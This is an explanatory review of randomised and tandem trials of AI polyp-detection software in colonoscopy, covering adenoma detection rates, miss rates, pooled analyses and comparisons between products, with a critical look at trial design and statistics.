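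The group that published the 2018 polyp-detection network also ran the first large randomised trial, at a hospital in Sichuan, China, from September 2017 to February 2018. Four of the eight endoscopists had done 500 or fewer colonoscopies. The software marked suspected polyps with a blue box on a second monitor and sounded an alarm, and the endoscopist had to check each one.

Among 1,058 patients, the ADR was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. The endoscopists found 262 adenomas in the software group and 160 in the other, but 83 of the 102 extra adenomas were about 5 mm or smaller. They also removed 114 hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, in the software group and 52 in the other. Withdrawal took half a minute longer with the software, but only about seven seconds longer excluding the time for taking samples. The endoscopists therefore did not inspect for much longer,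 though they may have inspected more attentively.

Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial*, reported a larger gain with GI Genius, a Medtronic product that draws a green box on the main screen. The trial included 685 patients at three Italian centres. All six endoscopists were experts who had each done more than 2,000 screening colonoscopies. The ADR was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it, and the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy was 1.07 with the software and 0.71 without it.

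This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the software did not lower the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers expected an ADR of 35% in both groups and planned to test for a benefit only if the software met that standard. It did so easily, and the increase in ADR was far greater than chance would explain. Because the researchers set this order of tests in advance, the positive result is sound.

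The paper's abstract gives an inspection time of 417 seconds with the software and 435 without it, while a table gives 7.3 and 7.0 minutes. These are nearly the same two numbers with the groups swapped, so it is unclear which group had the longer inspection, though the difference was about 18 seconds. Advanced neoplasia means cancers and advanced adenomas (adenomas that are at least 10 mm across or have worrying tissue features). Endoscopists found it in 45 of 341 patients with the software and 36 of 344 without. The paper gives the share without the software as 8.2%, but 36 of 344 is 10.5%. The correct percentage makes the gain smaller, and the gain was not statistically significant.

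The endoscopists in this trial assigned patients themselves, using a random list, just before each examination. If they could see the next entry, they could have chosen patients who seemed likely to have polyps for the software group. The two groups were similar in age, sex and reason for the colonoscopy, so this is unlikely to explain the 14-point difference.

Two larger trials of GI Genius, run in more ordinary conditions, found smaller gains. Healio's *Computer-aided detection in routine colonoscopy improves ADR by 4.1%* (2023) describes one of them, the French trial COLO-GENIUS, which randomised 2,015 patients at a single non-academic clinic near Paris. The trial's abstract, *Effect of real-time computer-aided detection of colorectal adenoma* (2023), describes the patients as consecutive adults scheduled for a full colonoscopy. The ADR was 37.5% with the software and 33.7% without it.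 The estimated difference was 4.1 points (interval 0 to 8.1).

The French endoscopists found no more advanced adenomas with the software than without it. The researchers concluded that CADe did not help with lesions that are harder to see, but they still recommended using it systematically. That recommendation depends on whether finding more small adenomas benefits patients, which the trial did not measure.

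The English trial COLO-DETECT also tested GI Genius in routine practice, with 2,032 patients at 12 National Health Service hospitals, according to EMJ's *COLO-DETECT*. Healio (2024) reports an ADR of 56.6% with the software and 48.4% without it, and 1.56 adenomas per colonoscopy with it and 1.21 without. Institut national du cancer (2023) gives an interval of 3.9 to 12.7 points for the difference in ADR. There were 25 adverse events with the software and 19 without it, and independent reviewers attributed none to the device. Medtronic paid for the trial. The researchers recommend the software to reduce cancers that appear after a colonoscopy, but the trial measured only what endoscopists found during the examination.

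### A trial in which the endoscopist did not know

In all these trials, the endoscopist could see whether the software was running. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, designed a trial to hide this. They randomised 1,010 patients at a branch of the Sichuan hospital to a colonoscopy with the real software or with a sham system. The output appeared only on a second monitor, which faced an observer rather than the endoscopist, and the observer reported the alerts.

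The endoscopists therefore worked with an observer and a running system in both groups. Neither they nor the patients knew who had the real software, so the endoscopists could not slow down, concentrate harder or relax only for those patients.

Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real software and in 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham (odds ratio 1.36, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). This is the best evidence that the alerts themselves lead doctors to adenomas, since extra effort cannot easily explain the difference. Consistent with this, the polyps that endoscopists overlooked and the software caught were mostly small and flat, had blurred edges and the same colour as the bowel lining, and often lay partly behind a fold or at the edge of the picture.

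The ADR gain in the blinded trial was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 8.8 in the open trial at the same hospital. The difference could be because endoscopists in the open trial knew which group each patient was in, but the two trials also had different patients, and the ADR without software was already higher in the blinded trial. Chance could also shift either gain by several points.

After randomisation, the researchers left out 24 patients from each group because they turned out to meet the exclusion criteria. Counting all 48 as patients without an adenoma changes the rates to 32.5% and 26.3%, and the difference remains statistically significant.

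This kind of blinding has limits, because an endoscopist might guess the group from how often the reported alerts led to a real polyp. Another person also told the endoscopist about the software's marks, whereas commercial products usually draw a box on the main screen, which may be easier to ignore. Antzoulas and colleagues still rate the trial's overall risk of bias as low.

### Trials with little or no gain

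An English trial tested GI Genius with endoscopists from the national bowel screening programme, who have high detection rates. Their patients were 60 to 74 years old and had a positive stool test. Antzoulas and colleagues report an ADR of 71.4% with the software and 65.0% without it. The 6.4-point gain was about the same as in the blinded Chinese trial, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The published figures imply that the trial had only about 300 patients per group and that the confidence interval for the gain ran from about −1 to +14 points. The result is compatible with no effect and with a gain as large as Repici and colleagues found.

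A 2024 trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada found a much smaller difference. The ADR was 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it, and endoscopists found 0.66 adenomas per colonoscopy in both groups. All 14 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When the researchers planned the trial, they had results from only one earlier CADe trial, the open one from Sichuan. They assumed an ADR of 18% without the software and 27% with it, and enrolled enough patients to detect a gain of that size.

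The ADR without software was twice what the researchers had assumed. With about 250 patients per group and a rate near 38%, a trial can reliably detect only a gain of at least 11 or 12 percentage points. The interval for the difference ran from −7.8 to 9.3 points, so the trial could not rule out a gain as large as the one in COLO-DETECT. The software, made by Pentax, had not been tested in a randomised trial before, and it may have been less useful than its rivals.

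The German trial in private practices tested EndoMind, a system that university researchers had built. It covered 914 patients at five practices, and more than 94% came for screening or for follow-up after earlier polyps. The ADR was 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it, a difference of 1.6 points (interval −4.5 to 7.7). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of nine points, based on four earlier trials. They estimate that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients per group to confirm a difference as small as 1.6 points. The usual formula gives nearly 14,000 per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

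The German endoscopists found 193 adenomas smaller than 6 mm with the software and 162 without it, but 66 larger ones with it and 98 without. The most likely explanation is that the comparison group happened to have more large adenomas, which would have raised its ADR and hidden part of any benefit. The software's boxes may also have drawn the endoscopists' attention to tiny growths and away from the rest of the image. The trial is too small to show which explanation is right.

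Two trials found no clear gain from CADe in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. These patients seemed a good group in which to test it because they need regular colonoscopies and their adenomas, though often small, are more likely than usual to have worrying tissue features. In *An artificial intelligence-assisted system versus white light endoscopy alone for adenoma detection* (2024), which included 430 patients at 17 centres, doctors found an average of 0.64 adenomas per colonoscopy both with GI Genius and without it.

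*Artificial intelligence-assisted detection and optical differentiation of colorectal lesions in Lynch syndrome* reports the larger trial, CADLY2, which Hüneburg, van Bokhorst and colleagues ran at nine specialised centres in four countries. They tested Fujifilm's CAD EYE software and analysed 733 patients. The ADR was 33.8% with the software and 30.9% without it (odds ratio 1.14, interval 0.83 to 1.57). The endoscopists knew which group each patient was in, but patients did not know until withdrawal began or, under deeper sedation, until the examination was over.

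*AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, gives the researchers' explanation that the endoscopists were experts who spent about 15 minutes on withdrawal, which left little for the software to add. An outside specialist, Alex Zhornitskiy, gave the same reason. The researchers also warn that their result does not prove the two methods are equally good, because they designed the trial to show a benefit, not equivalence.

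### Does a high baseline explain the weak results?

If endoscopists with a high ADR gain little from CADe, the gain should shrink as the control group's ADR rises. The table sorts 17 parallel-group trials by that rate. Antzoulas and colleagues report the two American trials, the Japanese trial of CAD EYE and the earlier trial in patients with a positive stool test. The German paper cites the trial at a Japanese community centre. The "screening trial" enrolled mostly people without an earlier stool test. All but one of the last three trials in the table had similarly high control-group ADRs.

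| Trial | ADR without CADe | ADR with CADe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan, open | 20.3% | 29.1% | +8.8 |
| Sichuan, double-blind | 27.6% | 34.1% | +6.5 |
| Lynch syndrome (CADLY2) | 30.9% | 33.8% | +2.9 |
| German private practices | 32.9% | 34.5% | +1.6 |
| French clinic (COLO-GENIUS) | 33.7% | 37.5% | +3.8 |
| American community practice, pragmatic trial | 34.4% | 42.5% | +8.1 |
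| American community practice, EndoVigilant software | 37.2% | 35.9% | −1.3 |
| Europe and Canada | 37.7% | 38.4% | +0.7 |
| Italy, 2020 | 40.4% | 54.8% | +14.4 |
| Positive stool test, earlier trial | 45.3% | 53.6% | +8.3 |
| Japan, CAD EYE | 47.6% | 59.4% | +11.8 |
| English hospitals (COLO-DETECT) | 48.4% | 56.6% | +8.2 |
| Taiwan | 53.3% | 58.5% | +5.2 |
| Screening trial, 2023–2025 | 53.9% | 54.7% | +0.8 |
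| Japanese community centre | 54.5% | 50.7% | −3.8 |
| Italy, positive stool test | 59.8% | 67.6% | +7.8 |
| English screening experts | 65.0% | 71.4% | +6.4 |

The simple average gain in ADR was about four percentage points in the eight trials with a control ADR below 40% and between six and seven points in the nine trials above 40%. The relative increase was about 14% in both sets. This comparison is crude because it does not account for trial size and mixes different products and patients, but it does not support the idea that a high control ADR by itself explains a negative trial.

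A high ADR does not reliably show that endoscopists miss few patients with adenomas. Suppose 80% of the patients at one clinic have an adenoma and the endoscopists find at least one in 60% of all patients. At another clinic, 40% have an adenoma and the endoscopists find at least one in 35% of all patients. The first clinic has a higher ADR, but its endoscopists miss 20 patients with adenomas in every 100 examined, compared with five at the second. Patients with a positive stool test have more adenomas than people having a first screening, so trials that enrol them start from a high ADR but still have room to improve it.

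Comparing endoscopists within one trial is a better test, because they see similar patients. The French researchers reported that endoscopists with the highest baseline ADR gained the least. In the German trial, ADR rose by 5.9 points among the four endoscopists with the lowest rates and by 0.9 among the others. But the German researchers sorted the endoscopists by their results in the trial's own control group. With roughly 50 control patients, an endoscopist whose true ADR is 30% would fall below the 25% limit by chance more than one time in five. That endoscopist's rate would then seem to improve with the software even if it had no effect. The interval for the low group's gain, from −7.9 to 19.3 points, also includes zero.

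Differences between products do not explain the pattern well either. GI Genius raised the ADR by 14 points in Italy and by four in France, and made no difference in patients with Lynch syndrome. The trials may have used different versions of the software, but an update is unlikely to have made it that much worse.

Long inspection is a more convincing explanation in CADLY2, because 15 minutes is more than twice the usual minimum. It does not explain the German trial's result, because there the software brought hardly any gain even though the median inspection without it took 6.5 minutes.

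The simplest explanation is that the true gain is modest and most of the trials were too small to detect it. If CADe raises an ADR of 33% by a relative 14%, to about 37.6%, a trial needs some 1,700 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. All the trials without a significant gain were much smaller. The intervals from the German trial, CADLY2 and the trial in Europe and Canada all include a gain of four or five percentage points. If this explanation is right, the early planners were wrong to expect every trial to repeat the first few large results.

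### Patients with a positive stool test

Many countries screen for bowel cancer with the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which looks for hidden blood in the stool, and offer a colonoscopy only to people with a positive result. Two trials from 2026 tested CADe in these people.

Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested a Taiwanese product, aetherAI Endo, at four hospitals with high adenoma detection rates. They analysed 1,356 patients, of whom 864 had a positive FIT. The others came because of symptoms, for screening or for follow-up of earlier polyps. The trial tested for non-inferiority, with the same 10-point margin as the 2020 Italian trial.

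Across all patients, the ADR was 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it. The difference was 5.2 percentage points (confidence interval −0.1 to 10.5), so the software was clearly non-inferior but not quite shown to be superior. Non-inferiority is easy to show for software that only adds alerts to the endoscopist's view. Endoscopists also found more adenomas per colonoscopy with the software (1.41 versus 1.20), but about three-quarters of the additional adenomas were 5 mm or smaller. The number of advanced adenomas was almost the same in both groups. Withdrawal took 0.8 minutes longer with the software.

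Among FIT-positive patients, the ADR was 65.3% with the software and 57.4% without it, a significant gain of 7.9 points. Among the other patients, it was 45.7% with the software and 46.5% without it, calculated from the published counts, so the whole gain was in the FIT-positive group. Hsu and colleagues rightly call this analysis exploratory. By a rough calculation, even if the software worked equally well in both groups, their gains would differ this much by chance about one time in eight.

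The extra adenomas changed doctors' follow-up recommendations. American guidelines set the date of the next colonoscopy by the number and type of adenomas. Under these guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group should return after three to five years rather than later, compared with 7.2% in the other group. Among FIT-positive patients, the shares were 13.2% and 7.3%. The share who should return after three years did not differ significantly under either the American or the European guidelines. A country's guidelines therefore affect how many extra colonoscopies the software causes. It is unknown whether patients benefit from returning sooner, since hardly any of their additional adenomas were advanced.

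In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding endpoint, the share of patients with at least one advanced adenoma. They randomised FIT-positive patients at three Italian centres to colonoscopy with or without GI Genius and analysed 1,009 of them. Endoscopists found an advanced adenoma in 21.3% of patients with the software and 20.5% without it. The ADR, a secondary endpoint, was 67.6% with the software and 59.8% without it.

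The counts of individual adenomas show why the two measures diverged. Endoscopists removed 922 adenomas in the software group and 675 in the other. Of the 247 extra adenomas, 238 were tiny, the kind least likely to matter soon. The numbers of larger adenomas were nearly equal, with 247 in the software group and 238 in the other.

An earlier trial of GI Genius also used advanced neoplasia as its measure and found no improvement, according to Lam and Liblik (2023), *Computer-aided detection does not improve neoplasm detection with colonoscopy*.

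The gains in ADR among FIT-positive patients were similar across trials. ADR rose by 6.4 points in the English screening trial, 7.9 in the Taiwanese subgroup, 7.8 in the Italian trial of 2026, and 8.3 in the earlier trial that Antzoulas and colleagues cite. The English gain was close in size to the others, and although it was not statistically significant, that does not mean there was no effect.

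### Trainees and less experienced doctors

Inexperienced endoscopists miss more adenomas, so CADe might help them most. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies had an ADR of 58.0% with the software and 47.9% without it. For senior doctors, the rates were 58.7% and 55.4%, according to the published counts. A larger gain for junior doctors is plausible, but the difference between the two gains is small enough to be chance.

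Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. In two of the trials, an expert examined each patient again after the trainee, and the review used only the trainee's findings from those trials. The pooled risk ratio for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 1.17 (interval 1.07 to 1.29), or about one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 15 colonoscopies.

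| Trial in the review | Doctors' earlier colonoscopies | ADR without CADe | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None done independently | 16.2% | 1.28 (0.87–1.89) |
| Japan | 0 to 20 | 61.0% | 0.96 (0.77–1.18) |
| United States | Median 84 in the first year of training, 468 in the third | 34.9% | 1.16 (0.99–1.36) |
| Hong Kong | Fewer than 500 | 44.5% | 1.29 (1.12–1.49) |
| Italy and Switzerland | Fewer than 2,000, working independently | 44.5% | 1.20 (1.02–1.40) |

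The benefit does not grow or shrink steadily with experience. The pooled figure is also no larger than usual. Shinozaki and colleagues estimate risk ratios from 1.15 to 1.26 for the three products with the best evidence, across trials with doctors at all levels. CADe clearly can help beginners, but it remains unproven that it helps them more than experts.

The Chinese trial is weaker evidence about CADe than it appears from its row, because the software also gave trainees feedback on withdrawal speed and on how well they were exposing the bowel lining. The American researchers randomised rooms and trainee days instead of patients, which suited a busy hospital but made the groups more likely to differ.

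Altal and colleagues rate the certainty of the ADR result as moderate. They calculate that the true risk ratio in a new, similar trial could lie between 0.95 and 1.46, so some training hospitals might see no gain. They found no increase in advanced adenomas (risk ratio 0.97, interval 0.73 to 1.29), though only 172 patients had one in the three trials that counted them.

In Hong Kong, trainees also removed harmless tissue more often with the software, at a rate of 52.1% compared with 35.0% without it. Experts may be better at dismissing false alerts, since neither Repici and colleagues nor Hsu and colleagues saw such an increase. None of the five trials shows whether trainees who learn with the software detect more adenomas once it is switched off.

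### What the ADR can and cannot tell

Within a randomised trial, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is a fair measure of whether the software helps endoscopists miss fewer patients with adenomas, because pathologists confirm each case and both groups draw on the same kind of patients. It is a much weaker measure of skill across trials, because the patients differ. Japanese trainees who had done at most 20 colonoscopies had an ADR of 61.0% without software, while the experts at the hospitals in Europe and Canada had 37.7%. About half of the Japanese patients had a positive faecal immunochemical test (FIT), and the European and Canadian trial excluded such patients.

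The ADR also excludes every adenoma after a patient's first. In the trial by Spada and colleagues, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which includes them, rose by 36%, while the ADR rose by 13%. A programme estimating how much extra work the software creates for pathologists would need the larger figure.

The ADR does not count sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale growths that can become cancer but that pathologists class separately from adenomas. In the trial in Europe and Canada, endoscopists found 76 of them with the software and 46 without it, although the ADR hardly changed. Similarly, endoscopists in the 2023–2025 screening trial in the table found serrated lesions in 9.0% of patients with the software and 6.0% without it. The German, Taiwanese and Italian trials of 2026 showed no such gain, so the benefit is uncertain, but a trial that reports only the ADR would miss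 it.

A more serious weakness is that a 2 mm adenoma counts as much as a 20 mm one. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, a cancer that appears between a colonoscopy and the next planned one. That research compared doctors who had reached their detection rates without software. A doctor with a high ADR probably also inspects more carefully, insists on a cleaner bowel and finds more large adenomas. CADe raises the ADR mostly by adding tiny adenomas, so an eight-point gain from software does not necessarily mean 24% fewer interval cancers.

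Advanced adenomas are a closer stand-in for cancer, but they are less common, so a trial needs many more patients to detect a change in them. Spada and colleagues had about 500 patients per group and would have needed about 3,000 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20.5% to 23.5%.

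## Repeat-examination trials and pooled results: which polyps the software adds

A parallel-group trial can show that CADe helps endoscopists find more adenomas, but not how many they still miss, which researchers can count only by examining the same bowel again. In a tandem trial, each patient has two colonoscopies in a row, one with the software and one without, in random order. The endoscopist removes the polyps found in the first examination, so any adenoma found in the second was missed in the first.

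### How a tandem trial counts misses

The adenoma miss rate is the number of adenomas found only in the second examination, divided by the total found across the two examinations. Suppose each of two groups of patients has 100 adenomas in total, and an ordinary examination finds 60% of those present while one with CADe finds 75%.

| | Ordinary examination first | CADe first |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas present | 100 | 100 |
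| Found in the first examination | 60 | 75 |
| Found in the second examination | 30 (75% of the remaining 40) | 15 (60% of the remaining 25) |
| Found in both together | 90 | 90 |
| Measured miss rate | 30 of 90 (33%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| True miss rate | 40% | 25% |

Both examinations miss ten adenomas in each group, so the measured miss rates are lower than the true ones. The design also exaggerates the relative benefit of CADe. The measured miss rate halves, while the true one falls by less than 40%, because the ordinary second examination in the CADe group finds a smaller share of the remaining adenomas than the CADe second examination does in the other group. Comparing only the first examinations is fairer. CADe finds 75 adenomas and the ordinary examination finds 60, a gain of 25%.

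In a tandem trial, each patient serves as their own control. The two examinations together show roughly how many adenomas each group had, so a chance imbalance in the number of people with adenomas matters much less than in a parallel-group trial, where the group with more such people would have a higher ADR even if the software had no effect.

The main weakness is that the endoscopist knows which examination is the second and whether the software was on in the first. In the American trial CADeT-CS, the same endoscopist did both examinations back to back, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Colorectal Cancer*. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* warns that endoscopists may learn from the first examination and behave differently in the second. An endoscopist who trusts the software might also hurry through the second examination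 after using it in the first. If the second examination in the CADe group found only eight of the 25 remaining adenomas instead of 15, the measured miss rate would be 10% (8 of 83) instead of 17%, even though the software had found no more adenomas.

Altal and colleagues treat the first examination as a randomised comparison in its own right, because a careless second examination cannot change what the first one found. They use the second only to estimate the miss rate.

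### What the tandem trials found

Four trials published between 2020 and 2022 all found lower miss rates with CADe. The miss rates in the table come from Antzoulas and colleagues, except those for the trial by Wallace and colleagues, which come from *Third Eye?*. The ADRs are for the first examination only, calculated from the counts that Shinozaki and colleagues list.

| Trial | Software and setting | Patients | Miss rate without CADe | Miss rate with CADe | ADR without CADe | ADR with CADe |
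|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | EndoScreener, one Chinese centre | 369 | 40.0% | 13.9% | 26.5% | 34.8% |
| Kamba and colleagues, 2021 | LPIXEL, four Japanese centres | 346 | 36.7% | 13.8% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| CADeT-CS, 2022 | EndoScreener, four American centres | 223 | 31.3% | 20.1% | 43.6% | 50.4% |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2022 | GI Genius, eight centres in Italy, Britain and the United States | 230 | 32.4% | 15.5% | 61.4% | 62.1% |

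The Chinese and American trials tested the same product, but it lowered the miss rate by 26 percentage points in China and 11 in the United States. Compared with the Chinese endoscopists, the American endoscopists missed fewer adenomas without the software and more with it. Both trials were small, so chance may explain part of the gap, and different patients and software versions may explain some of the rest.

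In the trial by Wallace and colleagues, the miss rate halved while the ADR hardly changed. *Third Eye?* also gives false-negative rates of 6.8% with CADe first and 29.6% with the ordinary examination first. In each group, the first examination found no adenoma in 44 patients, so these rates correspond to three and 13 missed diagnoses. Including these patients, 75 of 116 people (65%) in the CADe-first group and 83 of 114 (73%) in the other group were found to have an adenoma. Every patient had one examination of each kind, so the totals should have been similar. The group examined without CADe first probably included more people with adenomas by chance, which would have raised its ADR and hidden the software's effect. *Third Eye?* describes the result as a halving of the error rate for colorectal cancer, but the trial counted missed adenomas, not missed cancers.

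The additional growths found with CADe were mainly inconspicuous. In the Chinese trial, CADe reduced the miss rate for all polyps from 45.9% to 13.0%, with the clearest gain for polyps without a stalk. Wallace and colleagues found lower miss rates for lesions of 5 mm or less and for flat ones, in both the near and far halves of the bowel. In CADeT-CS, endoscopists using CADe missed fewer sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale growths that the ADR does not count.

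Other tandem trials have had less clear results. Antzoulas and colleagues describe one that measured misses only in the proximal colon, the half further from the rectum. The miss rate was 14.0% with CADe and 20.0% without it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.07). A Japanese trial of 94 patients had first-examination ADRs of 75% and 72%. The largest trial, however, which tested MAGENTIQ-COLO, showed a clear gain. Maas, Neumann and colleagues describe it as an international tandem trial in *A Novel Computer‐Aided Polyp Detection System in Daily Clinical Care*. According to Shinozaki and colleagues, first-examination ADRs among 916 patients were 37.2% with the software and 29.6% without it.

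Shinozaki and colleagues list a Chinese tandem trial of EndoAngel with trainees as showing no gain, probably in error. They report an adenoma in 47 of 227 patients with CADe and 48 of 229 without it. For the same trial, Altal and colleagues report an ADR of 16.2% without the software and a risk ratio of 1.28, which fits 37 patients with an adenoma in the comparison group, not 48. Shinozaki and colleagues may have counted adenomas that the expert found in the second examination. If so, their estimate for EndoAngel is too low.

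### The pooled figures

Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 cases in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, December 2024). CADe raised the ADR from 36.7% to 44.7%. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026) quote these ADR figures in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

| Per 1,000 colonoscopies | Without CADe | With CADe | Published effect (95% interval) |
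|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 367 | 447 | Rate ratio 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
| Patients with advanced neoplasia | 115 | 127 | Rate ratio 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |
| Adenomas found | 780 | 980 | 0.22 more per colonoscopy (0.16 to 0.28) |
| Advanced lesions found | 150 | 160 | 0.01 more per colonoscopy (−0.01 to 0.02) |

For every 1,000 colonoscopies, endoscopists using CADe find an adenoma in about 80 more patients and advanced neoplasia (a cancer or an advanced adenoma) in about 12 more. The 80 may be slightly too high, because the paper reports an adenoma detection rate of 44.7% with CADe, but its counts (7,098 of 16,253) give 43.7%. Applying the rate ratio to the 367 patients per 1,000 who have an adenoma found without CADe gives 77 more, with an interval from 55 to 103.

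For advanced neoplasia, the same method gives an increase of 18 patients per 1,000 (interval 2 to 37) instead of 12. The difference probably arises because the method gives small trials more weight than their size alone would, and small trials tended to report larger gains. An increase of 12 per 1,000 means that advanced lesions are found in one more patient for about every 80 colonoscopies.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) relies on the number of advanced lesions per colonoscopy, whose confidence interval includes zero. Saridakis and colleagues report a modest increase, based on the share of patients with at least one advanced lesion. Both measures show a gain of ten to 12 per 1,000, but only the second is statistically significant. The safest reading is that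 CADe probably helps find a few more advanced lesions, though the gain may be close to zero.

In the tandem trials, the pooled miss rate was 16.1% with CADe and 35.3% without it. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* gives a risk ratio of 0.47 (interval 0.36 to 0.60). These miss rates are close to those in the worked example and imply that a first examination with CADe found about 30% more adenomas than one without it (83.9% of the total against 64.7%). Across trials of both designs, CADe raised the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy by about 26%. Because the two increases are similar, careless second examinations are unlikely to have produced most of the fall in the miss rate.

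Soleymanjahi and colleagues warn that the trials differed in quality and size and that endoscopists could not be blinded to the software's use. Gotkine (2024), in *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate*, quotes their call for trials that randomise physicians instead of patients and count the cancers that appear after a colonoscopy. Saridakis and colleagues describe the certainty of the evidence as very low for clinically important outcomes, although the evidence for a higher adenoma detection rate is much stronger.

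### Mostly tiny polyps

In the pooled results, the extra adenomas found with CADe were less likely to be advanced than those found without it. Without CADe, about 150 of every 780 adenomas found were advanced lesions, or 19%. Of the 200 extra adenomas found with CADe, about ten were advanced, or 5%. These shares are rough because not every trial reported both counts and the advanced lesions include some cancers.

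Other reviews have similar results. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) pooled 13 trials with 4,156 participants and compared the mean number of polyps found in each size range. It reports the gain as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread between patients. By convention, the gain was small for polyps of 5 mm or less (0.21) and negligible for those of 6 to 9 mm (0.02) and larger ones (0.01).

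Results for the smallest polyps varied so much between trials that the true effect in a new trial could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.12 to 1.54. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for the smallest polyps and low for the others. One reviewer works for a company whose product was among those tested, though excluding that product made little difference to the results. The reviewers suggest using AI mainly to look for the smallest polyps. This is odd advice, because those polyps are the least likely to become cancer soon.

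For GI Genius alone, *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* (Sattar, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) found a risk ratio of 1.01 for advanced adenomas (interval 0.90 to 1.13). If 115 of every 1,000 patients have one found without the software, the interval ranges from 12 fewer to 15 more patients per 1,000 with it. An earlier pooled analysis of 12 trials, *Artificial intelligence–assisted colonoscopy for adenoma and polyp detection* (Shiha, Oka and Raju, 2023), also found no difference in advanced adenomas. MDedge (2023) similarly reports that, in a pooled analysis led by Cesare Hassan, the ADR rose by nearly a quarter with little effect on larger lesions.

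### How misses can halve while dangerous finds barely rise

Both results can be true, as an invented example with the pooled miss rates shows. Suppose a group of patients has 1,000 adenomas, 150 of them advanced.

| | Smaller adenomas | Advanced adenomas | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Missed without CADe | 333 | 20 | 353 |
| Missed with CADe | 151 | 10 | 161 |
| Found without CADe | 517 | 130 | 647 |
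| Found with CADe | 699 | 140 | 839 |

CADe cuts misses by more than half for smaller adenomas and by half for advanced ones. But endoscopists already find most advanced adenomas because they are large, so halving the misses adds only ten to the 130 found, and software that missed nothing would add only 20. Smaller adenomas are more numerous and easier to overlook, so they make up 182 of the 192 extra finds. A miss rate that counts every adenoma equally therefore mostly measures how well endoscopists find smaller ones.

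In the pooled trials, doctors using the software found 200 more adenomas per 1,000 colonoscopies but only 80 more patients with an adenoma, because many patients have several.

Tandem trials record so few missed advanced adenomas that they can hardly show whether CADe catches them. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a meta-analysis of seven trials that found lower miss rates for tiny adenomas and serrated lesions but no significant effect on advanced adenomas. The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that the software does not help find advanced adenomas.

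### Do some products work better than others?

No trial in these reviews compared two CADe products with each other, so reviewers have to compare them indirectly. For example, Shinozaki and colleagues report that ENDO-AID raises the ADR by 26% over ordinary colonoscopy and GI Genius by 15%, so the ADR appears to be about 10% higher with ENDO-AID than with GI Genius. A network meta-analysis makes such comparisons for many products at once. They are reliable only if the trials of each product had similar patients, doctors and methods, and they combine the uncertainty of both estimates. By a rough calculation, the interval for the ratio between ENDO-AID and GI Genius runs from 0.97 to 1.23, so the two may be equally good.

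The products with the most impressive results have the least evidence. Shinozaki and colleagues estimate a risk ratio of 1.75 for AQCS, based on one Chinese trial. When they apply it to a group in which doctors already find an adenoma in half the patients, the upper end of the interval is an impossible 1,240 patients with an adenoma per 1,000 examined. This shows how unsafe it is to apply a ratio from one small trial to other patients. Shinozaki and colleagues also treat SegNet and EndoScreener as separate products, with ratios of 1.43 and 1.21, although EndoScreener's developers built it on the SegNet network design.

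They rate the evidence for ENDO-AID, GI Genius and Fujifilm's CAD EYE as "high" in one table and as moderate in their abstract. The lower rating is more convincing. When they left out all trials linked to a manufacturer, only CAD EYE and GI Genius still showed a significant gain, and when they included only multicentre trials, only GI Genius did. This does not show that the other products fail, because smaller sets of trials give wider intervals. One member of the team works in a university department that Fujifilm endowed.

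Two other reviews from 2026 rank the products differently. Maida and Vitello (2026), in *Comparative Efficacy Of Different Computer-Aided Detection Products in Colonoscopy*, pooled 41 trials of 14 products. Ten products significantly raised the ADR, and three significantly lowered the miss rate. Three of the six products cleared for sale in the United States raised the ADR. They conclude that hospitals should judge each product separately. They also found no link between the comparison group's ADR and the size of the gain, which supports the view that a high baseline alone does not explain the negative trials.

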